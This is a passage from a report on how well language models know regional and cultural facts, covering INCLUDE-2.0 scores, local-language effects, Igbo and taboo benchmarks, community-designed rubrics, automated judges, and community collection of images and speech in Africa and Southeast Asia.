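| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 64.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37.5 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 29.5 |

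GPT-5.5 scored 13.6 percentage points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.3 points lower. The four commercial models (the first four in the table) fell by an average of 14.5 points. Models that anyone can download fell by almost the same average amount, 14.4 points, but from a lower starting point. A small one such as Llama 3.1 did barely better than guessing on region-embedded questions.

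Lucky guesses make the fall look smaller than it is. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On this assumption, GPT-5.5 could answer about 81% of the region-anchored questions and 63% of the region-embedded ones without guessing, a difference of 18 points. These figures are rough because real models can often rule out an option or two.

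The fall may not be due only to scarce knowledge, because the questions also vary in difficulty. GPT-5.5 did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, which include university mathematics and medicine. Some region-embedded questions could be hard even for people who grew up in the region.

Stronger models have since come out. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced a successor to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same month, reported 94.0% on Global MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Both documents predate INCLUDE-2.0, so neither reports a score on it. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* lists a score of 90.5% on the first INCLUDE for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.

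These results suggest that the newest models know more local facts than the ones in the table, but they don't show how much more they know in the languages where models do worst. Global MMLU covers Chichewa, but with translated American questions. MILU covers languages in which earlier models were already strong. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 92.2% of the Gujarati questions and 86.8% of the Malayalam ones, but 45.1% of the questions in Ewe, a language of Ghana.

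Romanou and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank languages or countries, because each has different exams. The figures are still useful for choosing a model. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average. Another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. A health service should therefore check the results for its own language before choosing the model with the best average.

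### Right in one language, both or neither

A model can answer wrongly because it couldn't read the question or because it didn't know the fact. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues asked the models every question again in English. If a model is right only in English, it probably has the knowledge but struggles with the original language. If it is right only in the original language, the local wording may have helped it recall the fact, or the translation may be poor. If it is wrong in both, it may not know the fact.

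The next table gives this split for all questions except the region-agnostic ones. The first and last columns follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Right in both | Only in the original language | Only in English | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 14% | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 12% | 4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 12% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 53% | 12% | 8% | 27% |
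| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 20% | 13% | 24% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong in both languages more often than it was wrong in just one, so better translation would correct only a minority of its errors on these questions. Llama had much more trouble with the original languages. Among the questions it answered correctly in just one language, almost twice as many were correct in English as in the original.

Guessing affects this table too. A model that guessed independently both times would be wrong in both languages only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The last column therefore probably understates how many facts the models lack, and some of the answers in the middle columns are lucky guesses.

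Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, but the share was 34.2% for Ghana, 30.0% for Nigeria and 25.3% for Ethiopia. Ghana and Nigeria together account for more than 14,000 questions, so small samples can't explain their results. Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had shares above 30%, but each had at most 259 questions.

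The Ghanaian and Nigerian questions come from exams in Ga, Twi, Hausa, Obolo and 15 other languages. None was originally in English, the official language of both countries. The questions therefore test what students learn in and about those languages, and models may answer more accurately about what Nigerians write in English.

It is also unclear whether the models simply lacked the knowledge. If so, they would have been right about a quarter of the time by guessing. On about half of Ghana's knowledge-dark questions they were right significantly less often than that, so many of them must have favoured the same wrong options. They may share a false belief, such as a Western assumption about a local custom, or the recorded answer may be wrong.

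Scores in two languages give reason to suspect that some of the recorded answers are wrong. In Galician, which closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish, the best model scored only 31.7%. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 23.3%, which is below chance and lower than a small, older Gemma model. Incorrect answer keys would produce such low scores, but very hard or badly extracted questions might too. Native speakers checked the extracted questions against the original exams, which should catch copying errors but not mistakes in the exams themselves.

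Ghana's results look more trustworthy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 45% and 56% in Ga, Dangme, Ewe and Dagbani, which would be very unlikely if most of the answer key were wrong. A real gap in knowledge is the most likely explanation for most of the failures, but people who took these exams would have to review a sample of the knowledge-dark questions to confirm it.

### How far to trust the labels and the exams

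GPT-5.5 assigned every question to one of the four types and made the English translations. To check the labels, two experts in AI independently classified 100 questions. In the paper's main text, 76% is the agreement between people and GPT-5.5. According to the more detailed appendix, the two experts agreed with each other 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them 79.5% of the time. Either way, at least a fifth of the labels are open to dispute.

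If these errors were random, they would hide part of the fall in accuracy. Suppose a model's true scores were 88% on region-anchored questions and 68% on region-embedded ones, and GPT-5.5 had mislabelled 15% of each type as the other. The measured scores would be 85% and 71%, so a 20-point gap would look like a 14-point gap.

Systematic errors could exaggerate the fall instead. GPT-5.5 classified facts by whether they were well documented in English, and it may have labelled some obscure because it couldn't recall them. Region-embedded questions would then be hard for GPT-5.5 partly by definition, and also for other models trained on similar data. The experts' agreement doesn't rule this out, because they read the questions in English and could have misjudged the same facts. Romanou and colleagues accept that they need an independent measure of how widely each fact is documented. One option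 is to count the pages in an open training corpus that mention the fact.

Translation errors may account for some of the answers that were right only in the original language. GPT-5.5 translated the questions without full human checks. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in the test, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make no sense in English. Translation errors can't explain the main result, the fall from region-anchored to region-embedded questions, because that comparison uses only the original versions.

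Exams also reflect what the authorities who set them think people should know. The questions from China include about 12,000 in Chinese but none in Uyghur or Tibetan, and those from Turkey are all in Turkish, with none in Kurdish. On disputed events, a model gets credit for matching the official answer. Romanou and colleagues point out that this penalises minority views, and that developers who trained models to do well on the test could spread official views. A model can therefore score high while knowing very little about how an oppressed caste or an Indigenous people sees its own history.

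### Whether the local language unlocks local knowledge

The four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English, but 18 of the 20 downloadable models did better in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Masked Advantage* that a local language gives models better access to local knowledge, but that weaker models read the language too poorly for this to show in their scores.

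Zhang and colleagues tested about 80 models in 13 languages. They used culturally neutral questions from Global MMLU and local questions from regional tests, each in both English and the local language. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, they estimated each model's ability θ on each set in each language, and each question's difficulty b, instead of comparing raw scores. They modelled the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

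On neutral questions, a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English measures how well it handles the local language. On local questions, the same difference also includes any advantage that using the local language gives in recalling local facts. Subtracting the first difference from the second should isolate that advantage. For Telugu and Nepali, the differences were −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on local ones, which leaves an advantage of 0.95.

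The table converts these units to probabilities, which are easier to read. It shows the chance of answering a question correctly in the local language when the average model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly in English.

| Languages | Neutral questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 23% | 43% |
| Bengali, Greek | 28% | 44% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 32% | 48% |
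| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 37% | 55% |

Models did better in English on neutral questions in every group. On local questions, English had only a small lead in most groups and no lead in the group with the most digital text. The advantage in recall was positive for 98% of model-language combinations.

Translation could distort this comparison, however. Global MMLU's questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the local questions were translated from the local languages into English. If models find translated questions harder, they will do better in English on the first set and in the local language on the second, even if language has no effect on what they recall. If translation cut the chance of a correct answer from 50% to about 41% in both sets, that would be enough for the subtraction to produce an apparent advantage of 0.7, close to what Zhang and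 colleagues found for most languages. They did have native speakers check the translations of the local questions, which should have limited the loss on that set.

INCLUDE-2.0 allows a better check, because all its questions were translated in the same direction, into English. GPT-5.5 did 9.1 points better in the original language on region-embedded questions, but only 2.7 points better on region-agnostic ones, a difference of 6.4 points. For the other three commercial models, the difference was between 5.2 and 7.9 points. Qwen 3 did worse in the original language on both types, by 2.0 points on region-embedded questions and 7.3 on region-agnostic ones, as we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' explanation. The advantage therefore remains when the method changes, although the names of local dishes or customs may simply be harder to translate than mathematics.

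Zhang and colleagues also found that models did especially well in the language of the country where they were developed. The advantage in Chinese was 1.44 for six models from China and 0.74 for the others. Poor translation should affect all models about equally, so this difference suggests training matters too. The difference also fits the earlier finding that chatbots followed the Iranian custom of *taarof* much better in Persian than in English.

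For a service that uses a leading model, these results are a reason against translating users' messages into English first, as the system in Sibande's Malawian example did. The case is weaker for small models that read the local language badly. It is also weaker for languages like Ewe, because Zhang and colleagues tested no sub-Saharan African language, and a local language can't help a model recall a fact it never learned. The benefit also varies within one language. Averaged over 22 models, questions from China were 3.6 points easier in Chinese than in English, while those from Hong Kong were 1.2 points harder.

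### Everyday knowledge

Exams rarely cover what people eat for breakfast or what children do after school. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this kind of knowledge. Native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays, such as when people in a region usually have dinner. For each of the newer places in the test, at least five local people then answered the questions without search engines or language models. A question could have several correct answers.

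The best competing system averaged 59.5% when it had to write a short answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model that the organisers ran with a simple prompt for comparison, got the same average. On a multiple-choice version in English, the best average was 94.8%, partly because the wrong options come from other countries and a model can rule them out. GPT-4.1 chose the right option for 84.9% of the questions about Morocco, but wrote an accepted answer to only 31.2% of them in Arabic and 43.4% in English.

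Its short answers are also a separate test of the masked advantage. The table shows some of the 13 places with people's answers in both English and a local language.

| Place and local language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
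| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |

GPT-4.1 did better in the local language in eight of the 13 places. The five where it did better in English include the places where the local language is Irish, Basque or Sri Lankan Tamil, for which less text is available than for French or Japanese. Ecuador is an exception, since GPT-4.1 did better there in English than in Spanish. The overall pattern is what Zhang and colleagues would expect from a model that reads some languages much better than others.

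The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. An answer has to match one that the local people gave, apart from differences such as accent marks and word endings. When one team had people grade the Persian answers, they gave scores 18 points higher than the software did. If the software wrongly rejects more answers in Irish or Moroccan Arabic than in English, part of the gap between languages comes from the scoring. Five people also can't list every common snack, so even another local person would not get full marks.

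Scores on the older part of the test may be too high. Its questions have been public since 2024, and some systems scored 100% for China. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on these questions, so the results here cover only the newer datasets.

The competition also treats culture mostly as nationality, a limitation that Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer that local people gave most often. A model could therefore be marked wrong for describing what a minority in Sri Lanka or Morocco eats for breakfast.

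## What test scores miss and how communities can judge a model

Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, so multiple-choice tests can make a model look better informed than it is. GPT-4.1 did better on everyday questions about Morocco when it could choose from listed answers than when it had to write its own. The gap was much wider in a test about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers.

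### Choosing an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAB-Igbo, a benchmark of 296 questions about food, festivals, kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. The questions draw on community sources, and native speakers revised or removed any they could not agree on. Each question exists in English and Igbo, both as multiple choice with four options and as an open-ended question that the model must answer with an explanation of two to four sentences.

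An Igbo linguist scored the explanations for 59 of the questions, giving each 0 to 2 points for cultural accuracy and 0 to 2 for language quality. The table shows six of the eight models, with the linguist's scores averaged over English and Igbo prompts.

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Accuracy of explanations (0–2) | Language of explanations (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
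| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 |

On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%, and no other model explained more than 4.5% correctly. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models now know about the Igbo.

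The wrong options probably made the multiple-choice version too easy. One question is about a proverb meaning that the extended family shares resources before the nuclear family does. One wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could reject that from its tone.

The low scores for explanations depend on the judgement of one linguist, who labelled 93% of the English answers as mainly invented. Another expert might have given more credit for partly correct answers. The linguist also scored cultural richness and suitability to the situation, but these scores add little information because richness matched accuracy on every answer, and each model's average for suitability was within 0.02 points of the midpoint between its accuracy and language scores.

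Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that explained Igbo culture better in Igbo. Its accuracy score rose from 0.24 with an all-English prompt to 0.78 with an all-Igbo one. This fits the evidence that stronger models recall local facts better in the local language, and extends it to an African language, though only for one model.

Developers often use a model as an automated judge because having experts read every answer is slow and expensive. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other models' explanations, its scores agreed closely with the linguist's on language (a kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (0.11). Gemini gave an average accuracy score of 0.57, while the linguist gave 0.05. Gemini had itself explained only about a quarter of the answers correctly, so it often lacked the knowledge to judge the other models' explanations. But because there was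 only one human judge, part of the gap could also come from the linguist's strictness.

### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

Even a model that can state a fact may not use it when it matters. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, a green hat is an insulting gift because it implies that a man's partner is unfaithful. Yes-or-no questions checked whether a model knew each taboo, and other questions hid the taboo in an ordinary request. To invent an example, a user might ask for a birthday message to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague, and a model would fail if it wrote the message without a warning.

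In English, GPT-4o mini both recognised and broke 68% of the taboos. The figure was 63% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and similar for Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Qwen model. All four date from 2024 or 2025. Recognising a taboo seemed to make almost no difference, since GPT-4o mini broke about 71% of those it recognised and 73% of the few it did not.

These figures may exaggerate how much the models knew. GPT-4o mini answered only 76% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, yet He and colleagues count it as recognising 95% of the taboos. Each taboo had three or four questions, and perhaps one right answer was enough to count. If so, a model that guessed at random would be credited with recognising about nine taboos in ten.

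The models' failure to respect taboos doesn't depend on that count. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, gave offending answers to 87% of the hidden-taboo questions in English. OpenAI's older GPT-4o wrote the questions and graded the answers, though its grades agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.85). Some of the taboos came from travel blogs, where outsiders may have misunderstood or exaggerated a custom, but three experts checked each one.

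*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI agents showed much less cultural awareness while browsing the web than in simpler tests. To know how a model will behave on a task, a developer therefore has to test it on that task.

### Assumptions built into the questions

Uzor and colleagues criticise BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of everyday knowledge, for asking what the main Thanksgiving dish is in Northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween. Communities there observe neither holiday. BLEnD relied on local people for its questions, but questions like these could still appear if its makers reused one country's questions in another. If the answer key names a dish, a model gets no credit for correctly saying that there is no Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria.

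In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) look for recurring faults in prominent culture benchmarks. Of the 21 in their table, they fault 16 for letting a few annotators stand for a whole culture, six for treating countries as cultures, and six for assuming that members of a culture agree. SeaExam, for instance, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. The counts are rough, because they handpicked the benchmarks and their text sometimes contradicts the table. Their main objection comes from anthropology, which treats disagreement as a normal part of any culture. A test that keeps only the majority's answer removes that disagreement, as does a majority vote among annotators.

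Minorities within countries get the least attention in benchmarks. According to Bagheri Nezhad's summary of a 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues, the 105 benchmarks surveyed concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

A test can miss regional knowledge even when a community writes the questions. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as people from two Igbo states: Imo, the reference point for standard Igbo, and Ebonyi, whose dialect is underrepresented. Each model's scores for the two states differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But every question had the same right answer for both states, so the test could not have detected regional knowledge.

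*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) objects to "trivia-centered" testing, which reduces culture to isolated facts. It points out that accepting only one correct answer penalises valid alternatives. INCLUDE-2.0's exam questions have the same limit. The paper also argues that tasks with no cultural label can depend on culture. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a scorer used to American business emails might mark down as padding.

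### An audit with scoring problems of its own

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, each with a single indisputable answer. It found 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and traced them all to one contributor. Of the 362 questions about the Global South, 128 are about Colombia, so a count by country would make the test look more diverse than it is. The founding dates come from Spanish colonial records, so these questions leave out the history of the people who already lived there.

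The audit's scores are much less convincing than these counts. Zahra and colleagues gave each question 0 to 2 points on six criteria, with more points for a narrower view of knowledge. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 points, and the 50 comparison questions they wrote averaged 0.64. One criterion, dependence on English sources, accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it and every comparison question scored 0. The other five criteria together account for only 0.14. The audit's definition of a score of 1 also says that sources in other languages exist, yet Zahra and colleagues conclude that every SimpleQA question requires English ones.

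Two raters scored 52 of the questions independently and then discussed their disagreements. Even after that, their agreement was worse than chance on two criteria, individualist framing and the absence of the Global South (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.24 and −0.40). The comparison between regions also has errors. Questions about the Global North average 0.83, although every question should score at least 1. The regional groups add up to all 4,326 questions, although Zahra and colleagues say they left out the 128 about Colombia.

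### Letting a community set the standard

Rida Qadri and other researchers have proposed "thick evaluation", in which people from a culture discuss what a model's output means to them instead of checking it against a fixed list of features. The name echoes the anthropological term "thick description". A thin description might record that a man closed one eye, while a thick one would explain that he was winking, and why.

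Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, reached a similar position after planning a more conventional test. They listed many cultural elements, from hairstyles to festivals, and asked 34 people in online workshops how to use the list to score generated images. Participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. One Rohingya man said he had tried almost every AI platform, and that even precise descriptions produced faces and objects that did not look Rohingya.

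The workshops also showed that discussion can bring out reasons that an average rating would hide. A participant from South Africa thought a generated picture of children using technology in a Congolese village reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa. A participant from the UK noticed how regimented the children looked, which reminded her of images that aid organisations distribute.

Kiden and colleagues ask evaluators to state their own background and write down what they expect an image to include before they generate any. The evaluators then rate at least three images per model and discuss the results with others from the same culture.

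Developers still want scores they can recalculate for each new model. To produce them, evaluators can choose a specific setting, ask community members what makes an output good or bad, and turn their reasons into a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). The evaluators then rate outputs, record where people disagree, and check any automated judge against human ratings. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried most of this with three communities in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*.

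The study was narrow in scope and used plain requests such as "a photo of a guide cane". The participants were ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and eight from neighbouring Kerala. For each community, researchers who belonged to it chose two objects that mattered to that community.

In hour-long online workshops, participants saw generated images and real photographs, or heard descriptions of them. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why. All three groups cared whether the object would work and whether it was distinct from similar objects. Blind participants rejected canes that looked like walking sticks, which are used mainly by sighted people. They also preferred braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading notes, to have braille keyboards, although versions with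 ordinary keyboards are common. That preference was a choice about how they wanted the public to see them, which a model could not have made for them using factual knowledge alone.

The researchers turned these reasons into five to ten yes-or-no criteria per object, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. A guide cane, for example, must be long and straight, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

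Participants disagreed about a third of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues left the most contested points out of the rubrics, including whether a cane may have red reflective tape. This made scoring simpler, but they accept that it can favour the dominant view within a community. The finished rubrics matched the majority's verdict on over 80% of the workshop images, but this is a weak check because the rubrics came from discussions of the same images.

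### Checking the automated judge

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object with five models, including DALL-E 3 and GPT Image-1. A researcher and GPT-4o each applied the rubric to every image. For comparison, the last column below shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's agreement with researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
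|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| *Kasavu* saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan Vallam* (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Agreement was around 80%, but for four of the six objects GPT-4o did worse than a judge that never looked at the pictures. It was clearly useful only for the guide cane. None of the boat images met the community's rubric, yet GPT-4o passed 17% of them. A developer who relied on it would wrongly think that image generators sometimes depict the boat correctly.

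GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement. Many of the criteria it judged badly were ones that participants considered most important. Newer models may be better judges, but a developer would have to repeat this check to find out.

Automated judges can do better with text. In *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026), GPT-5 scored models' explanations of social norms, and its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators on a sample of 400 answers. GPT-5 is newer than the judges in the other two studies, and it could compare each explanation with a reference, such as a written statement of the norm.

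A model's scores can correlate highly with an expert's and still be too lenient. In the Igbo study, Gemini's suitability scores correlated at 0.88 with the linguist's but were 0.79 points higher on average, on a scale of two points. Vo and Koyejo's annotators followed a rubric they had been given, so the results suggest that GPT-5 can apply a written standard, but members of the culture might not accept that standard.

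### What community evaluation costs

Community evaluation takes much more work per question than a multiple-choice test. Johnson and colleagues needed workshops with 27 people to produce rubrics for six objects, and companies would have to cover thousands of communities. The small numbers also limit what the results show. If one in ten Kerala residents holds a preference, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that nobody in a group of eight holds it, even if the researchers recruit at random.

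Scores from different communities are also hard to compare. An image passes only if it meets every criterion, so a longer rubric is harder to pass. If an image has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it passes a five-item rubric 33% of the time and a ten-item one 11% of the time. The low pass rate for drums therefore doesn't prove that models know less about drums than about canes. When people rate images instead, the same average can mean different things in two countries. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale, while Americans gave high scores more readily. Rubrics and ratings are better suited to comparing several models within one community, or following one model over time.

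It may also be unclear who can speak for a community. Johnson and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and held the workshops in English, which excluded anyone in Kerala or Tamil Nadu who doesn't speak it. They treat their participants as experts on their own experience and don't claim that the participants represent everyone. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, 29 of the 34 participants described themselves as experts. Experts may know a tradition well but disagree with most of its members about how outsiders should see it.

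Paying participants fairly is also difficult. Participants in the UK received £75, while those in India received 500 rupees, about £5. Local wages may explain some of this difference, but people in both countries did similar work for the same project.

Johnson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to decide where full workshops are worthwhile. A model drafts a rubric and a few community members correct it. GPT-4o's draft for the saree overlapped substantially with the community's, so a short review might have been enough. Its draft for the braille notetaker was wrong about how blind people use the device, and community members' corrections would have shown the developer that it needed a full workshop.

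## Collecting data with communities, and who controls it

Community members who can explain why a generated picture is wrong can also supply the photographs, recordings and text that models lack. Collecting this material takes much longer than downloading web pages, and somebody has to decide what happens to it afterwards.

In African language technology, this way of working goes back largely to Masakhane, a grassroots network that began in 2019 and later led to the language hub Chair directs. Speakers, translators and engineers, many of them volunteers, worked together to build datasets and translation systems for languages that large companies had neglected.

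### Crowdsourcing, crawling and generating

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of collecting images for SEA-VL, a dataset about the cultures of 11 Southeast Asian countries. First, they asked people to submit their own photographs with captions in English and their native language, and at least two other people checked each submission. Second, they used software to select relevant images from existing web collections. Third, they used image generators to create pictures of local dishes, landmarks and traditions.

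| Method | Time | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | 85 days | About 10,000 images | At least 89% culturally relevant, captions rated 2.94 out of 3 |
| Filtering crawled images | 4 days | About 1.27 million images | About 85% culturally relevant, captions rated 2.42 out of 3 |
| Generation | Not reported | None kept | Best model rated below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different counts of 8,000 crowdsourced images and 495,000 crawled ones. Even using the lower figure for crawling, it produced about a thousand times as many images per day as crowdsourcing. Cahyawijaya and colleagues therefore recommend crawling for large training sets and crowdsourcing for difficult tests, where quality matters more.

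Crawling has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. The software kept an image only if it was similar enough to a set of reference pictures from the region, and about one image in 750 passed. According to the paper's list, the two reference sets had no pictures from Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste, so an image from those countries was probably more likely to be kept if it resembled something in a neighbouring country. The software then removed about 450,000 images as duplicates. When people checked the pairs it had rated most likely to be duplicates, only 49% were, so it may have discarded a couple of hundred thousand distinct pictures.

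Crowdsourcing also left gaps. Contributors in Indonesia and Singapore, which had closer links to the organisers, sent far more photographs than those in Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. But the contributors had chosen to take part, while the owners of the crawled pictures had no comparable chance to agree. Contributors were also instructed to blur faces and number plates.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues call image generation "completely unviable". They tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. But a generator can't reliably depict a ceremony that was missing from its training data, so generated pictures are least useful where the gaps in that data are largest.

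### What volunteers add to the web

Crawling also can't find what nobody has put online. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes World Wide Dishes, a dataset built by volunteers who filled in an online form about food from their own cultures. Community ambassadors shared the form through social networks, and the researchers designed the site to work on slow mobile connections. In two months they gathered 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

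In a comparison by name, 462 of the volunteers' dishes (60%) had no match in WorldCuisines, a larger dataset built from Wikipedia. Variant spellings may account for some of these. The volunteers' entries were also more detailed for some countries. WorldCuisines has ten kinds of Italian stuffed pasta but only one entry for "pottage", with a photograph of potato and truffle, whereas Nigerian volunteers submitted three distinct pottages, *adalu*, *úkwà* and *akìdì*.

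The dataset is too small to train a large model, but it is useful for testing one. Magomere and colleagues prompted three image generators with dish names, and volunteers from six countries reviewed the images. DALL-E 3, which newer models have replaced, showed the right food in 83% of images for American dishes, 54% for South African ones and 15% for Cameroonian ones. DALL-E would not generate images of *maharagwe ya nazi*, a Kenyan and Tanzanian dish of beans in coconut milk, presumably because *nazi*, the Swahili word for coconut, is spelled like the English word "Nazi".

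### Three large speech collections and a Māori archive

For languages that people speak far more than they write, projects usually have to record speech themselves. African Next Voices is one of the largest efforts. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes it as a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria, with support from the Gates Foundation. It aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty languages. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part, and *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part.

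*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate collection that Google and five African partners built between 2021 and 2024. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has taken a different approach to control. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes the broadcaster's speech recognition work.

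| Collection | Size | Speakers | Languages | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 3,005 hours | About 4,700 | 5 | Open licence, with a request form |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | About 3,000 hours | About 2,350 | 7 | Open licence |
| WAXAL | Over 14,100 hours, of which about 2,340 have transcripts | Over 5,000 | 27 | Open licence |
| Te Hiku Media | About 5,000 hours | Not stated | Māori, with some English | Controlled by Te Hiku Media |

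Tests show that the South African, WAXAL and Te Hiku recordings improve speech recognition. Wanzare and colleagues offer the Kenyan recordings for the same purpose but don't report training a system on them. The projects also differed in what they recorded, whom they asked and who would control the result.

### Purpose, limits and recruitment

A project first has to agree on what the data are for, because their purpose determines what people talk about. The Kenyan team allotted 40% of its recordings to farming and food, and ended up with about 1,105 hours on that subject and 254 on health. A system trained on these recordings may therefore recognise crop names better than a pregnant woman's account of her symptoms. That priority is reasonable for a farming service, but Wanzare and colleagues present it as the project team's choice and don't describe asking speakers what they needed.

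Before recording starts, projects also need to decide what not to collect, since nobody can take back a secret once other people have copies. The Kenyan team had native speakers check prompts for taboos, such as those around health, and the South African team told contributors not to share personal information. These precautions can fail when people talk freely. Diack and colleagues accept a small risk that WAXAL still contains unintended content. More than 80% of its audio has no transcript to search for a person's name or the location of a burial ground.

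Recruitment depends on people the community already trusts. In a project in Kenya, local mobilisers, often respected community figures, invited contributors and helped them with the recording app. Many people were still reluctant to give their phone and identity card numbers, which the project needed for payments. Others expected cash as soon as they finished. The app crashed often at first and didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones, which shut out some of the people the project most needed to reach.

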